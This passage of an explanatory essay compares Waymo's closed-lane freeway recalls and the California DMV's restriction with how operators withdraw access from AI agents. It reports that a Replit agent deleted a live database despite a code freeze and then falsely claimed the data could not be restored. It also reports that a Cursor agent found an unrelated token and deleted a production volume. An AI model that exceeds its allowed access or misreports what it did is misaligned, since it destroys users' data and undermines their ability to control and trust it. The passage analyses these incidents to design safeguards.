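In the autumn, the cars entered closed lanes again. According to the second recall report, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. The wording suggests that the update mainly kept cars away from closures, which would not help a car that reached one.

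The eleven events took place over 40 days. At that rate, there would have been about 18 between the return of public rides in late July and the start of October, but the published list starts on October 1. If the list is complete, something probably changed in the autumn. Waymo may have been driving many more freeway miles, or crews may have closed more lanes. A new software release could also have undone part of the repair. The second recall, unlike the first, includes Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, so newer cars may also have contributed.

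This also means that Waymo could have had two clean months after the return and taken them as proof that the repair had worked.

The counts also don't show whether the June update helped. There were 13 events in April and May and 11 in October and November. The update may have prevented most entries if the cars met five times as many closures in the autumn, but it may have done very little if they met half as many. Measuring its effect would require a count of the closures that the cars passed correctly, which neither recall's published totals include.

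Waymo has had similar trouble with a repair on city streets. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's late-2025 software update for stopped school buses had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

### Waymo's account

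Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events. According to Quartz (2026), the company stressed in June that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving, notified state and federal regulators itself and chosen to file the recall. In November, it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It also pointed to its overall record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

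Waymo deserves some credit for giving up a popular service within a day in May, before anyone was hurt and without an order from a regulator. But the 82% comparison leaves out freeways. The eleven entries without a collision are also weak evidence of safety, because they are consistent with a collision in as many as 24% of entries. The people most at risk are road workers, who stand in a closed lane because they expect no traffic there.

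Waymo took its cars off freeways one day after the May events, but in October and November it kept the service open for more than five weeks after the first listed event. Part of the reason may be that the autumn events were spread out, while the seven in May happened in one day and were harder to ignore. A company that waits for a cluster of events before withdrawing an expansion will react late to a fault that appears twice a week.

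### What regulators can restrict

On November 11, the California DMV changed Waymo's permits to bar driverless operation and driverless testing on every freeway in the state, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department cited two incidents from the previous week. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 appeared to try to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

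The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", a finding that allows it to restrict the service first and examine the company's response afterward. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" for the events of May 18, so Waymo had already had a chance to fix the problem by less drastic means.

The department can restrict a permit by road type, area, hours or fleet size. Each option suits a different kind of fault:

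| Restriction | A fault it suits | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Cars enter closed freeway lanes | The same confusion at road work on city streets |
| Area | Cars handle one district's steep or flooded streets badly | Similar streets elsewhere |
| Hours | Cars pass school buses that have stopped for children | Buses outside the usual hours, such as on field trips |
| Fleet size | Many stopped cars block the same streets | The risk from each car that still drives |

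In 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and about two months later it suspended the company's driverless permits. The freeway restriction is much narrower. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, although some trips now take longer. A regulator that can bar a service from one type of road has less reason to delay than one that can only shut the whole service down.

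The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective. The company must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD. This requirement covers more than closed lanes, which makes sense because the I-280 incident involved police cars. But the DMV has not published a pass mark or a decision date.

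A pass mark based on closures would make the condition clearer. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If 20 such cars each passed five closures a night, they would reach 3,000 in 30 nights. All the cars would have to run the release that Waymo planned to deploy, and the closures would have to vary, since passing the same closed ramp 3,000 times would show little about other closures.

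The DMV has authority only within its state. Waymo chose to pause freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. NHTSA can act nationwide, but its recall process is better at tracking whether a company has installed a remedy than whether the remedy works. For the June recall, the agency required eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. Companies use such reports mainly to state how many vehicles they have repaired, and by June 29 Waymo could already report 100%.

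Waymo's second November recall, filed the same day, covers cars that stopped following an officer's hand signals at an intersection. It came after a collision in which something had briefly hidden the officer from view. Waymo finished that update on November 6, before it filed the recall. For closed freeway lanes, by contrast, the only remedy so far is to stay off freeways. Rivers compares this to Waymo's first response to its flooding recall earlier in the year, which also restricted where the cars could drive.

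### Taking access away from an agent

The retailer has to stop its agent from paying refunds itself, because no regulator like the DMV can do so. Suppose it has set refunds for late parcels to be approved automatically, then finds that the agent often refunds parcels that arrived on time. It then has to take four steps in a specific order.

1. **Revoke the credential.** The retailer should cancel the key or token that the agent uses to reach the payment service. If it only removes the refund tool from the agent's menu, the key still works for any other program that holds a copy. Some services check only a token's expiry date, so a one-hour token can keep working for up to an hour after someone closes the account. The retailer should therefore try a small payment with the old key to confirm that it fails.
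2. **Stop work in progress.** A scheduled run may start again overnight, and a helper agent may have a credential of its own.
3. **Restore the settings.** The retailer should return to the last configuration that it validated, including the instructions and the agent's memory. If the agent has stored a note that late parcels qualify for refunds, it may go on promising them after the rule has gone.
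4. **Repair the damage.** Someone has to list everything the agent did under the failed setting and decide what to do about each item.

The third job may be impossible to complete. If the supplier has retired the old model, the retailer can restore its own settings but not the agent that passed its tests. Nobody has tested the old settings with a different model, so the retailer's own trigger list requires at least a short retest.

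The fourth job is usually the most expensive. Emails already sent stay in customers' inboxes, and refunds already issued stay on their cards. The retailer could ask for the money back, but many customers would ignore the request and some would stop shopping there.

If the retailer holds each automatic refund for 24 hours, it can cancel the last day's payments when it finds a fault. The hold prevents more wrong payments if someone checks refunds while it lasts. Suppose the agent handles 160 late-parcel refunds a day and 2% are wrong. If the retailer notices the fault after five days, the agent has approved 16 wrong refunds, and the retailer can cancel only about three of them. If someone checks a sample every morning and notices within a day, the retailer can cancel nearly all of them.

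### Permissions that expire

The retailer can also set a permission to expire unless someone renews it. Hsu and colleagues suggest this for an agent's whole reliability profile, but it works for a single setting too. Auto-approve for late parcels could last 30 days, after which the agent would go back to asking an employee.

If the setting that widens an envelope expires, the envelope shrinks unless someone makes a case for keeping it, whereas an ordinary setting stays in force until someone objects. California's deployment permits have no expiry date, so they work like an ordinary setting, but its testing permits have to be renewed.

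Many services already issue credentials that last only an hour, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. But software usually renews them automatically, so nobody has to reconsider whether the agent needs the access. To ensure that someone does, renewal has to require a person's approval and some evidence, such as the last month's sample of checked refunds.

If a permission expires on the busiest day in December, hundreds of customers could wait for an employee who isn't there. The retailer can avoid this by setting renewal dates in quiet months. A harder problem is that managers who face 40 renewals a month may start approving them without reading them, as users do with permission prompts, so it makes sense to reserve expiry for permissions that can cause serious or irreversible harm.

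### Replit in July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze. According to his public posts, it deleted the live database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him it could not restore the data. Lemkin tried a rollback himself, and it worked.

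The freeze was only an instruction. The agent still had write access to the live database, although it could have built and tested the application on a copy. Lemkin complained that the product gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. The supplier therefore took the access away for other customers as well as for Lemkin.

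The agent's false statement about the rollback shows that an operator planning a withdrawal who asks an agent what it has done, or whether the damage is permanent, may get a confident wrong answer. The database's logs and backups are better evidence.

### PocketOS in April 2026

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported a faster and more serious loss. A coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it had a problem with its credentials. It searched for another token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

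Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the deletion removed them too. Railway later recovered the data and changed its service to delay deletions of this kind.

A review of the agent's settings would probably have missed this, because nobody had given the agent the token and its task was confined to a test environment. The excess access came from a file that the agent could read, which contained a token that could do far more than its owner intended. The most useful changes were therefore at the hosting provider, which could make the deletion reversible no matter which agent or person requested it.

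Both accounts come mainly from the customers who lost data, and neither shows how often agents cause such losses. But they do show that either an instruction or a test environment can fail to limit an agent that can reach a working credential.

### Cars and agents compared

| | Waymo's freeway service | The two coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| How the failure developed | Repeated entries over months, with no reported collisions | One deletion, complete within seconds or minutes |
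| Who could stop it | Waymo's safety committee or the DMV | The user or a supplier |
| What was withdrawn | Driverless freeway driving, first by Waymo and then by the DMV | Easy access to live data at Replit, and instant deletion at Railway |
| What resuming required | In California, evidence that satisfies the DMV | No outside approval |

Waymo had warnings before any reported harm. A car that enters a closed lane leaves video and sensor data, and the police or a passenger may notice. The two coding agents gave their users no comparable warning, because the first visible sign was the missing data. Faster monitoring would not have saved a database deleted in nine seconds. For actions like that, the operator has to set the limit beforehand, with a narrower credential, a delay or a separate backup.

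For slower failures such as wrong refunds, an agent's operator can detect problems as quickly as Waymo can, if it looks for them. But nobody outside the retailer sees the pattern, because customers who get $40 by mistake don't report it, whereas a robotaxi in a construction zone can make the news.

Authority to stop is simpler at the retailer, where the finance manager can turn off auto-approve immediately. But the finance manager works for the company that benefits from the automation. In May, Waymo's own committee stopped the freeway service. In November, after eleven more events, the DMV acted first in California. An internal stop is faster if the company uses it, but outside authority matters most when the company has already tried to fix the problem and believes the fix worked.

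The biggest difference is the proof needed to resume. Waymo has to satisfy a regulator that has already seen one repair fail. The retailer could turn auto-approve on again the same afternoon, after someone edits a sentence in the agent's instructions. The retailer should write down the condition for resuming when it withdraws the permission, before anyone has a fix to defend. For late parcels, it could require the agent to pass every case it got wrong, plus new cases of the same kind that the person who wrote the fix has not seen. The agent would then repeat full validation and restart at the first stage of the rollout.
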